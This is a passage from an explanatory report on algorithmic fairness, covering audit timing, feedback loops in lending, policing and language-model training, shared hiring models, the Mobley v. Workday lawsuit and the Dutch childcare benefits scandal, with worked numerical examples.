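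Delay is another difficulty, because a lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses this problem and stresses that harmless changes in the data should not trigger costly action. Selection rates are available immediately and can sometimes reveal a group's base rate. Under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption, the hospital in the first example could calculate Group A's new base rate from its selection rate alone, as (38% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 40%. It would still have to check some diagnoses, because the selection rate could have risen for another reason.

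### Fixed dates or triggers?

Most laws tie audits to a fixed schedule or to changes in the system. New York City requires yearly bias audits. Colorado's 2024 AI act combined yearly assessments with a new one within 90 days of a substantial modification, but the state replaced it in 2026 with a law that requires neither. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially. It also requires providers to collect performance data throughout a system's life, but Liu points out that the Act doesn't specify what should trigger a review.

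Audits on a fixed date are easy to enforce and don't depend on anyone noticing a problem, and a missing audit is obvious. Their main drawback is delay. If a disparity can appear at any time of year, a yearly audit will find it after six months on average. In the earlier benefits example, where a three-point difference caused about 125 extra wrongful refusals a month, that delay means about 750 extra wrongful refusals. A quarterly audit would reduce the number to about 190 but require four times as many audits.

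An audit triggered by an update could come sooner, but the owner usually decides whether an update is substantial enough to require one. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies how an auditor can check whether selection rates are equal across groups when the owner keeps changing the model, including which updates would keep the rates equal. This could spare a company an audit after such an update, provided the auditor can confirm what changed. But audits triggered by updates would have missed the drift in Cook County's southern suburbs, where the slope moved by nearly a fifth while assessed values stayed the same.

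Liu instead proposes that the county track the ratio of assessed value to sale price for cheap and expensive homes, and order a full audit when the two ratios diverge. This trigger suits property tax unusually well, because every sale provides an independent check on the assessor's estimate. A hiring system has no equivalent, since an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. Liu acknowledges having no evidence that such a trigger works better than a fixed date.

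The two approaches fail in different circumstances, so using both is sensible. Frequent, inexpensive checks can catch a large change early, and a scheduled audit can look for slow changes, faulty data and groups that nobody was monitoring. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) suggests looking for such groups by having software search for clusters of patients for whom a model works poorly, whether or not they match a demographic category. EU law already requires manufacturers to monitor medical devices throughout their working life, so this search could become part of that monitoring.

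*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a system in use in Taiwan that staff audit for fairness every quarter. The audits check, among other things, whether nurses with different levels of experience get their fair share of undesirable shifts. Automatic alerts go to a committee that meets monthly and includes managers, an ethicist, a lawyer and a nurse elected by colleagues. With only 156 nurses, the measurements will often be noisy, but the committee can ask the people affected whether an alert reflects a real problem.

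Before any audit, someone has to decide which results will require action. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* recommends setting a minimum performance level for each group before release, repeating the test at set intervals and naming the person responsible for it. None of the studies it reviewed had set such a minimum. Without one, a hospital alerted to a gap must decide how large a gap to accept when it already knows the gap's size and what it would lose by switching the system off.

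## How a system's decisions shape its own future data

House prices in Cook County would have changed whichever method the assessor used, but in other cases a system's own decisions change its future data. For example, a bank's lending model determines who gets the chance to repay a loan, and the bank may train its next model on those repayments. This feedback loop can preserve or enlarge a disparity even if nothing outside the system changes.

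### Three feedback loops

| Loop | What the decision affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selective outcomes | Whose results anyone learns | A bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid |
| Directed attention | Where staff look and make records | Police find more crimes in the districts they patrol more |
| Changed circumstances | People's later lives and records | A borrower who defaults has a lower credit score next time |

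In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and divided loops more finely, into five types. They treat selective outcomes and directed attention as one type because both change the data that developers use to train or test a model. But the two need different remedies, because a bank has no outcomes for the people it rejects, while a police force has too many records from some places and too few from others.

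A decision based on a prediction can also change the outcome in a way that makes the prediction look more accurate than it was. If a bank charges a borrower more interest because its model rates her as high-risk, the higher payments make her more likely to default. If she defaults, the bank's data will appear to confirm the model's prediction.

A system can also affect its future data by driving people away. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers. Some of these speakers stop using it, so the company collects less of their speech, and the next version may serve them even worse. Customer surveys may not reveal the problem, because the people the system served worst are no longer customers.

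### What a bank never learns about the people it rejects

Outcomes that exist only because of an earlier decision are usually called *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example, since a court can see how a defendant behaves on release only if a judge releases that defendant. It also cites research on credit models in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented how accurate and fair the models were for all applicants.

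An invented example shows how large the error can be.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay a loan | 800 | 600 |
| Approved | 800 | 300 |
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 270 |
| Repayment rate among borrowers | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 720 ÷ 800 = 90% | 270 ÷ 600 = 45% |

The bank can calculate the repayment rate, which is the same for both groups. It can't calculate the true positive rate, because it doesn't know that 330 of the people it rejected in Group B would have repaid. An auditor with the bank's complete loan records couldn't calculate it either.

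Some mistakes also last longer than others, because a bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Its model estimates a 70% chance for people with uneven incomes, but the true figure is 85%. The bank rejects them all, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the model. If other banks use the same model, nobody collects it. If the model instead estimates 85% for people whose true chance is 70%, the bank lends to them, sees too many defaults and corrects the model. Over time, most of the remaining mistakes will be ones that wrongly exclude people.

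Even researchers with unusually good access face this limit. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an online lending platform provided the risk variables from its model, records of 79,251 loans made in 2019, and 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including some it had rejected. The main analysis covers the 2019 loans, so it can compare how different groups of borrowers repaid, but not how rejected applicants would have repaid. Statistical methods can estimate these missing outcomes, but only with assumptions about the rejected applicants that the lender's data may be unable to confirm.

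### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police start with 60 records from District A and 40 from District B. Officers add a record only when they discover a crime on patrol.

| New records | District A's share if every patrol goes where there are more records | District A's average share if patrols follow the records in proportion |
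|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| 100 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| 900 | 960 of 1,000 (96%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

If every patrol goes to District A because it has more records, all the new records come from there, and it soon appears to have nearly all the crime. Splitting the patrols in proportion to past records does not correct the error either, although it looks fairer. District A has 60% of the records, so it gets 60% of the patrols and produces, on average, 60% of the new records, which seem to confirm the old ones.

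Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the proportional version. In their model, a weighted coin toss decides where one officer goes each day. They compared the records to coloured balls in an urn, where a ball is drawn and put back, and another of the same colour is added if the officer finds a crime. When the districts have equal crime, District A's long-run share of the records depends on chance and is centred on its starting share, so more patrols do not bring the records closer to an even split on average. If the districts start with 60 and 40 records, District A's share will end up between about 50% and 69% in 95% of cases. If they start with six and four, the spread is about three times as wide.

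The result is worse when crime rates really do differ slightly. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in District A and an 11% chance in District B. District B should get about 52% of the patrols. If patrols start evenly split, District B correctly produces 52% of the new records. But as records accumulate, more patrols go to District B and find more crime there, so its share of new records always stays slightly above its share of patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that District B eventually gets every patrol.

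The change may take far longer than any police software stays in use. If each district starts with 50 records, then on the model's average path the police would need about 7,000 more before District B's share reached even 60%. The change was much faster in a simulation based on Oakland, California, in which the difference in crime was larger and old records gradually dropped out. The district with the most incidents should have received 57% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the system moved towards sending all of them there.

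Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop because they enter the data regardless of where police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the same Oakland district a long-run share of about 60%, only three percentage points too high. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate and that patrols don't affect what they report.

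### Correcting the records for where police went

The proposed correction is to discard more of the records from heavily patrolled districts. When an officer discovers a crime, the police keep the record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the 60:40 example, this gives:

records kept from District A = 60% of patrols × crime rate × 40% kept = 24% × crime rate

records kept from District B = 40% of patrols × crime rate × 60% kept = 24% × crime rate

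If crime is equal in the two districts, the police will keep equal numbers of new records from each. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, they will keep records in the ratio of 10 to 11. They could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from the more heavily patrolled district, as survey researchers do with groups they have oversampled. Either method changes the data before it enters the software, so the police don't need access to the vendor's code.

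Ensign and colleagues tried the correction on PredPol, a commercial product, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct rates. The correction made them vary around the correct rates, though they were still noisy.

The correction assumes that an officer on patrol discovers crimes in proportion to how many there are. Suppose crime is equal in both districts, but officers in District A record twice as many offences per patrol because they stop more people. District A's share of the corrected records would still settle at 67%. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might fail if this assumption doesn't hold, and they cite considerable evidence that crime reporting is uneven. The method also needs some patrols in both districts, because a district that officers never visit produces no records to reweight.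 Its goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, which residents who experience patrols as a burden might dispute.

### When a loan lowers the borrower's credit score

In lending, a decision can change the applicant as well as the data. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank whose borrowers gain 75 points on their credit scores if they repay and lose 150 if they default:

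expected change = 75 × chance of repaying − 150 × (1 − chance of repaying)

A loan leaves the borrower's expected score unchanged when the chance of repaying is 150 ÷ (75 + 150), or two-thirds. It raises the expected score if the chance is higher and lowers the score if the chance is lower. Someone with a 90% chance gains 52.5 points on average, while someone with a 50% chance loses 37.5.

If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only on borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. It therefore rejects people with chances between 67% and 80%, whose scores a loan would raise on average. An equal-selection rule, which makes the bank lend to the same share of each group, could help a disadvantaged group by reaching these people. But it could also lead the bank to lend to people with chances below 67%, whose scores a loan would lower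 on average. In this invented example, Group B has 100 applicants, and the bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Share of Group B with loans | Chance of repaying, last 20 people added | Expected change for each of them | Average change across Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 points | +10.5 points |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | −37.5 | +4.5 |
| 80% | 30% | −82.5 | −12.0 |

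Without a rule requiring the bank to lend to the same share of each group, it lends to 20% of Group B. Raising that share to 40% helps the group. At 60%, the group's average credit score still rises, but by less than it would have without the rule. At 80%, the score falls. The outcome may depend on Group A, because if Group A is much larger and has better credit, the most profitable share to apply to both groups will be close to the one that suits Group A.

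Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, equal selection lowered the expected average score of Black applicants. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank had to be more cautious with everyone, and equal selection did not lower that average. A rule that equalised true positive rates did not lower it in either case, although Liu and colleagues proved that such a rule can do so under other conditions.

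These results depend on the chosen numbers. If a default removed only 75 points, a borrower with a 50% chance of repaying would break even on average, and equal selection could extend loans to more applicants before doing harm. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a rejection leaves a score unchanged. If the bank underestimates how often a disadvantaged group repays, equal selection is less likely to do harm, because the extra borrowers are more likely to repay than the bank estimates.

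Valdrighi and colleagues extended the model to the borrowers' next application and identified when a fairer policy also benefits the lender. With a break-even point of 80%, a loan to a borrower with a 79% chance of repaying costs the bank, on average, only a twentieth of the profit on one repaid loan. If she repays, she returns with a higher score and is a more profitable customer. If she defaults, the bank rejects her next time and loses nothing more. Her chance of repaying is also above two-thirds, so the loan raises her expected score. A slightly lower lending threshold can therefore benefit both the bank and the borrower.

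The bank is less certain to benefit if it narrows the gap partly by lending to fewer people in the better-off group, because it then has to gain more from its new borrowers than it loses by turning customers away. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that the lender's gain doesn't prove borrowers are better off. If the bank measures its performance by how often its predictions are wrong, defaults can improve that measure by making people easier to classify as bad risks.

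### Simulations over many rounds

Real systems make decisions repeatedly, and few of the formulas above can model this over long periods. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates three systems under hundreds of combinations of settings. One is based on NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioid painkillers. It uses records such as how many doctors have prescribed to a patient. A patient whose doctor refuses to prescribe enough pain relief may visit other doctors, and those visits can raise her score.

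| Simulation | Measure of disparity | Average result | Setting that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Difference between districts in predicted hotspots | Rose from 0.7% to 21.5% | How much crime police found outside the hotspots |
| Opioid risk | Difference between men's and women's average scores | Rose from 0.25% to 2.9% | Type of model |
| Lending | Difference between Black and white approval rates | Rose by 3.2% | The lender's decision rule |

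The measures differ, so the table doesn't show that policing is the least fair of the three. The averages also depend on which settings the researchers included. In the policing simulation, they assumed that police found 80% to 100% of crimes in the hotspots but only 20% to 50% elsewhere, and the simulation showed what could follow from that difference. The disparity increased less when police found more of the crime outside the hotspots.

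In the lending result, disparity rose less when the lender maximised profit than when it equalised true positive rates, but this doesn't necessarily mean the final gap was smaller. She and colleagues measured the increase from each lender's starting point, so a lender that began with a wide gap and kept it would do well on this measure. They present the tool as a way to identify which choices deserve attention before release, and say it doesn't need a perfectly accurate model of the world for that purpose.

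*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) reports simulations of Baltimore. In an example with 40 officers, patrols were spread less evenly across neighbourhoods on day 300 than on the first day.

### Language models trained on their own output

Text written by language models is now common on the web, where developers collect text to train new models. If a model associates nursing with women, later models trained on its output may learn the same association.

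Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with a small model. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 occupations, then had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the opening words of real biographies, and in the other it wrote complete biographies after being shown three real ones. After each round, they tested the model's general knowledge and measured how much its recognition of occupations in human-written biographies differed between men and women.

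| Round | Gender gap, continuing real openings | General knowledge | Gender gap, writing from examples | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42% | 13.2 | 42% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42% | 16.4 | 41% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 40% | 18.8 | 39% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 36% | 15.6 | 29% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 34% | 13.9 | 27% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32% | 13.5 | 25% |

After one round, the gap had grown in both versions while general knowledge had hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the model's overall performance could have missed the problem. The changes often followed existing stereotypes. For example, the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors.

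When the model wrote from examples, the gap later returned almost to its starting level. This is poor evidence of recovery, because by then the model did no better than chance on general knowledge questions with four possible answers, and its accuracy at recognising occupations had fallen from 80% to 72%.

Proskurina and colleagues also restarted from the same model before each round, so that only the generated text could carry the bias forward. The gap still grew, to 17.9 in one version and 18.9 in the other.

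The model had about half a billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and the experiment covered only gender and occupation in English. It also used more machine-written text than a careful developer would. Earlier research that Proskurina and colleagues cite found that keeping enough human text in the training data can prevent or reduce the general loss of quality. The experiment did not test whether the same amount would also stop the bias from growing.

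### What researchers observed and what they assumed

Most of the evidence here that feedback loops increase disparities comes from mathematics, simulations and one laboratory experiment. Many of the simulations start from real data but rely on assumptions about how people or institutions respond.

| Study | What was real | What the researchers assumed or created |
|---|---|---|
| Ensign and colleagues | Oakland's past incident records | Patrols and the crimes they discovered |
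| Liu and colleagues | Credit scores and repayment rates from 2003 | Lending decisions and changes in scores |
| She and colleagues | Credit scores and hospital records | Crimes, and how people and records changed over time |
| Proskurina and colleagues | A working language model and human biographies | The repeated training on its own text |
| *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* | A lender's loans and applications | No simulated loop, and no test of one |

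*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes an investigation of police software in use by the news organisation The Markup, which found that predictions were often many times higher in US neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. This doesn't show that a feedback loop caused the disparity, because unequal records from before the software arrived could have produced the same predictions on the first day.

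Neither the lending audit nor the police investigation follows a system from its decisions to new data and then to more unequal decisions. To observe a policing loop, researchers would need several years of patrol logs and predictions, a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, and comparable districts without the software, because crime and police tactics change for other reasons. A lending study would have to follow rejected applicants as well as borrowers.

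The existence of these mechanisms is more certain than the size of their effects. A bank cannot observe whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan, and an officer cannot discover a crime on a street nobody patrols. How much this missing data widens a disparity depends on how often the organisation retrains its model, what other data it uses and how much discretion its staff have.

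### How a loop can shrink a disparity

Pagan and colleagues found that loops can reduce bias as well as preserve or reinforce it. If a bank lends to more people in Group B and most of them repay, their scores rise and the bank gains evidence that they are good customers. The next model may then approve more Group B applicants, even without a fairness rule. The same loop harmed Group B when the bank lent to people who were likely to default.

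Organisations can also use data that their own decisions did not create. The Oakland simulations used estimates of drug use from a public health survey, which asks people about drugs regardless of where they live. A police force could compare such a survey with its own records and investigate where they disagree. Survey data can be wrong too, since people may lie about drug use, but repeated police visits to the same street don't increase those errors.

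Another remedy is exploration, which means making some decisions partly to learn from them. In the example of two districts with equal crime, the police could assign 10% of patrols at random, half to each district, and send the rest in proportion to the records. If they put all the new records in one file, it would take about 100,000 records, on average, to bring District A's share down from 60% to 55%. If they instead estimated crime using only the records from the random patrols, 400 of those records would typically give a share within 2.5 percentage points of the correct 50%. The police therefore need to record which patrols were random.

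A bank could make test loans in the same way. Suppose it lends to 200 people with uneven incomes whom its model gives a 70% chance of repaying. If their true chance is 85%, the bank will earn as much as it makes on 50 repaid loans and learn the true rate to within about five percentage points. If the model was right, the bank will lose as much as it makes on 100 repaid loans, and about 60 borrowers will default and lose 150 credit-score points each. Smaller loans would reduce the losses on both sides, although people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one.

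Exploration is much harder to justify when the decision concerns someone's freedom. Valdrighi and colleagues mention the ethical problem of deciding bail by coin toss. Detaining people at random would jail some whom the court would otherwise have released, and releasing people at random could put others at risk. A court therefore has more reason than a bank to look for other evidence before experimenting on people.

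## How errors fall repeatedly on the same people

A bank that wrongly rejects an applicant does less damage if the next bank accepts them. If both banks use the same model, or models built from the same data, the second will probably reject them too. Outcome homogenisation means that many organisations make the same bad decision about the same people because the organisations share a model, a vendor or data.

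### Ten employers and one model

Suppose everyone applies to ten employers, and each employer rejects 50% of Group A and 60% of Group B. If the employers decide independently, the chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, for Group A and 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, for Group B. If all ten use one model with the same threshold and the same information about each person, they all reject the same 50% of Group A and the same 60% of Group B.

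Many arrangements lie between these two. Ten employers that buy from five unrelated vendors, two employers to each, make five separate decisions about each applicant:

share rejected everywhere = (rejection rate)^(number of separate decisions)

| Separate decisions | Group A rejected everywhere | Group B rejected everywhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 3.1% | 7.8% | 4.7 points |
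| 2 | 25% | 36% | 11 points |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

An auditor who checks each employer separately will find an impact ratio of 40 ÷ 50, or 0.80, in every row. The average number of acceptances doesn't change either. But people need only one job, so giving one applicant ten acceptances doesn't make up for giving another none.

Group B's relative disadvantage is largest when the employers decide independently, because its members are then six times as likely to get nothing. But only about 60 in 10,000 of them get nothing in that case, compared with 6,000 when all the employers share a model.

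### Is sharing a model harmful in itself?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if nothing unusual goes wrong and the algorithm is more accurate than what each member used before. Suppose 100 qualified people all apply to the same two employers. Each employer's recruiter identifies 75 of them, and the recruiters' mistakes are unrelated, so both miss only about six. A shared model that identifies 80 is more accurate than either recruiter, but both employers miss the same 20 people.

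In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman are concerned with fairness to the person rejected. People turned away by one employer for an arbitrary reason, such as a quirk in its data, can apply to another employer with different quirks. If a whole industry rejects them for the same arbitrary reason, they may have nowhere else to apply. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes shared systems as bottlenecks and points out that few organisations can afford to build their own.

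Organizations can also use different models built from the same components, such as training data or a general-purpose model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether this makes outcomes more alike, and found that sharing training data reliably did. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss much of it. Results for models adapted from one general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. Toups and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems for text, images and speech and found people whom every available system misclassified. When one system improved, the benefit went mostly to people whom another system already classified correctly.

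Hedden and Raghavan (2026) are less worried. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, they argue that an analogy with crops, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest, doesn't settle whether shared algorithms are bad. They also argue that a single system can contain many different algorithms, and that such an ensemble can do at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better. In the example of the two recruiters, a vendor could build a model of each recruiter and give each employer a different one, again leaving only about six qualified people without an offer.

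This is a good objection to the claim that sharing is always harmful. It is less reassuring about the systems vendors sell, because each employer pays for the best ranking of its own applicants, and nobody pays the vendor to count the people rejected by all its customers.

Models can agree because they are all correct. Ten perfect hiring models would all reject an applicant who couldn't do any of the ten jobs. To show that errors fall repeatedly on the same people, a study needs data on who was qualified, and most of the studies below lack it.

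### Where real hiring systems lie

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to pick out people who played the games the way the employer's current staff did. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average, and employers were very unlikely to consider the rest.

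Some employers used exactly the same model, but few applicants were assessed by the same one twice. More often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics stored an applicant's results and reused them for 330 days. Playing badly once could therefore count against an applicant throughout that period.

| Positions applied to | Rejected everywhere, if independent | Observed | If one model decided everything |
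|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 10% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4% | 42% |

The second and fourth columns are rough calculations that assume every position rejected the average 42%. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. By the rough calculation, ten applications gave people about as many chances as four independent ones. Applicants therefore had fewer real chances than there were employers, though the system was far from the extreme in which one model decides everything.

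It's hard to say how much of this came from sharing a vendor. Real applicants differ in ability, so even unrelated employers would tend to reject some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with the field experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to large US companies, where rejections by different employers were nearly independent. But the experiment's designers had made the fictional applicants about equally appealing, which removes the main reason for unrelated employers to agree, so the comparison probably overstates the vendor's effect.

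The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 of its applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to models that people with similar applications had faced, the share rejected everywhere fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

The pooling problem in New York's audits also appears in these data. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, 10.6% of them had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so the researchers expect they undercounted the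 disparities.

Language models may reduce the number of separate decisions further. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from different companies. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented job candidates, with one candidate's name and graduation date changed to suggest a different race, gender or age. The study compared each model before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well.

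All ten models passed over the same 5.6% of candidates before post-training, and the same 17.3% afterwards. Much of the added agreement probably came from better judgement, because the models had begun to weigh skills and degrees more consistently. But the post-trained models were also 3.6% less likely to choose older candidates, a change that appeared in eight of the ten. The share of candidates whom every model passed over ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, mainly because of age.

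The ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so leading commercial models may behave differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated employers that each used a language model to pick applicants to interview. Somewhat more applicants got no interview when all the employers used models from one company or when they all used the latest models. Buying models from different companies may therefore protect applicants less than it seems to.

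### Mobley v. Workday

The main legal test of a shared hiring vendor is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit filed in California in February 2023. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it and got none of them. Some rejections allegedly arrived within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

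| Question | The applicants' claim | Workday's answer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who turns applicants down? | Workday's tools score, rank and screen them | Employers choose the settings and make the decisions | The judge found the claim plausible enough to proceed |
| Do the tools disadvantage protected groups? | Yes, including Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people | The tools look only at job qualifications, and Workday tests them | No ruling |
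| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Yes | No | The judge rejected this claim |
| Can applicants sue together? | Yes, because they all faced the same system | No, because employers used different tools in different ways | Preliminary approval for the age claim, with a hearing due on 9 March 2027 |

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let people over 40 join the age claim, but at that stage the judge mainly asked whether the allegations were plausible. In June 2026, the same judge allowed claims under California law from people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because the alleged conduct happened at Workday's California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*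 (2026) reports that she also let a plaintiff argue that the software can infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment. She did not find that it does, and Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that Workday had disputed only whether the plaintiff could add the claim at that point.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider class actions that the applicants requested in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined, and that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500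 that had not.

That comparison would be persuasive if it used rejection rates. Most applications fail at any employer, so one would expect applicants to report rejections from both kinds of employer whether or not the features discriminate. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on.

Mobley's record doesn't settle the matter either. The applicants cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications by chance. But if Mobley applied for jobs where 2% of applicants get an offer, 13% of people would get none.

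Workday argues against a group lawsuit on the grounds that every employer's settings and job descriptions change the result. If so, someone with a low score at one company could do well at the next, which is also a reason to think the software doesn't homogenise outcomes. The pymetrics study can't resolve this. The lawsuit alleges that Workday's tools incorporated pymetrics, and Workday replied that it only connects customers to other companies' AI. None of the three features named in the November filing is a pymetrics game.

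### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Many organisations can also repeat the same accusation without sharing a model. In the Netherlands, about 583,000 households receive a childcare allowance, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. One department of the tax office pays the allowance, checks it and claims it back. Between 2004 and 2019, the department wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters.

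Some entered the process through a risk classification model that used nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as scoring applications for the likelihood of errors. In 2020, the regulator called the department's processing of second nationalities "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", as NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported. The department should have deleted those records in 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018.

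The tax office also kept a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, people on the list could not find out why they were on it, and being listed raised their risk score for childcare benefits. An unproved suspicion in one system thus counted against them in another. Officials also acted without the model in a 2014 case, when they stopped payments to about 300 parents because they suspected the parents' childminding agency.

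The department then required parents to prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs, and for years officials and courts treated the allowance as all or nothing. Suppose a family received €10,000 towards childcare that cost €12,000, and could prove paying only €1,500 of its €2,000 share. A proportionate rule would reclaim about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family owed the full €10,000 for that year and could owe as much again for the next. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

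Debt made it harder for families to recover. Officials refused affordable payment plans to parents they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence. Some families lost their homes, and some couples separated. Authorities placed more than 1,100 children from affected families in care between 2015 and 2020, according to Statistics Netherlands. But when the agency later compared affected families with similar ones, it did not find that the scandal had made child-protection measures more likely.

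To see how much of this the algorithm caused, suppose 10% of families in each group make a small mistake, and a biased algorithm leads officials to check 10% of Group B but only 5% of Group A.

expected repayment = chance of a check × chance of a mistake × amount reclaimed

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate rule (€417) | €2.09 | €4.17 |
| All-or-nothing rule (€10,000) | €50 | €100 |

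In this example, the model doubles Group B's expected loss, and the repayment rule multiplies both groups' losses by 24. An unbiased model would have spread the harm more evenly but left most of it in place. The model also cannot have caused all of the wrongful treatment, which goes back to 2004, because the tax office began using it in 2013.

The official inquiries reached a similar view. The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, investigated three decades of policy on benefit fraud. The first conclusion of its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law", 2024), blames wrong choices in how the state designed, carried out and changed its laws. In its response, the cabinet acknowledged that the inquiry had criticised the executive, the courts and the legislature. An earlier parliamentary report had called the victims' treatment an "unprecedented injustice",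 and the government resigned over it in January 2021 (DutchNews, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021).

Most of this happened before governments published AI principles. In May 2019, the Netherlands joined other countries in adopting the OECD's principles, which call for fairness, transparency and a way for people to challenge an AI system's decisions. The tax office still held the dual-nationality data then, and told the regulator that it had deleted all of it only by mid-2020, according to Pinsent Masons. But the state had long been bound by stronger rules. Article 1 of the Dutch constitution requires equal treatment and forbids discrimination, and privacy law already restricted the use of nationality, so the failure can't be blamed on voluntary or overly vague commitments. DutchNews (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that the tax office did not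 assess human rights risks before using the model.

The regulator fined the finance ministry €2.75 million over the nationality data in 2021 and, according to DutchNews (2022), €3.7 million over the blacklist in 2022. The dispute over profiling continues. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes reports that more than 50 of the tax office's algorithms were unlawful. The tax office called that exaggerated, because the regulator had only questioned whether they complied. Amsterdam has tried out a welfare model designed to avoid such bias.

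### Who gets a mistake reversed

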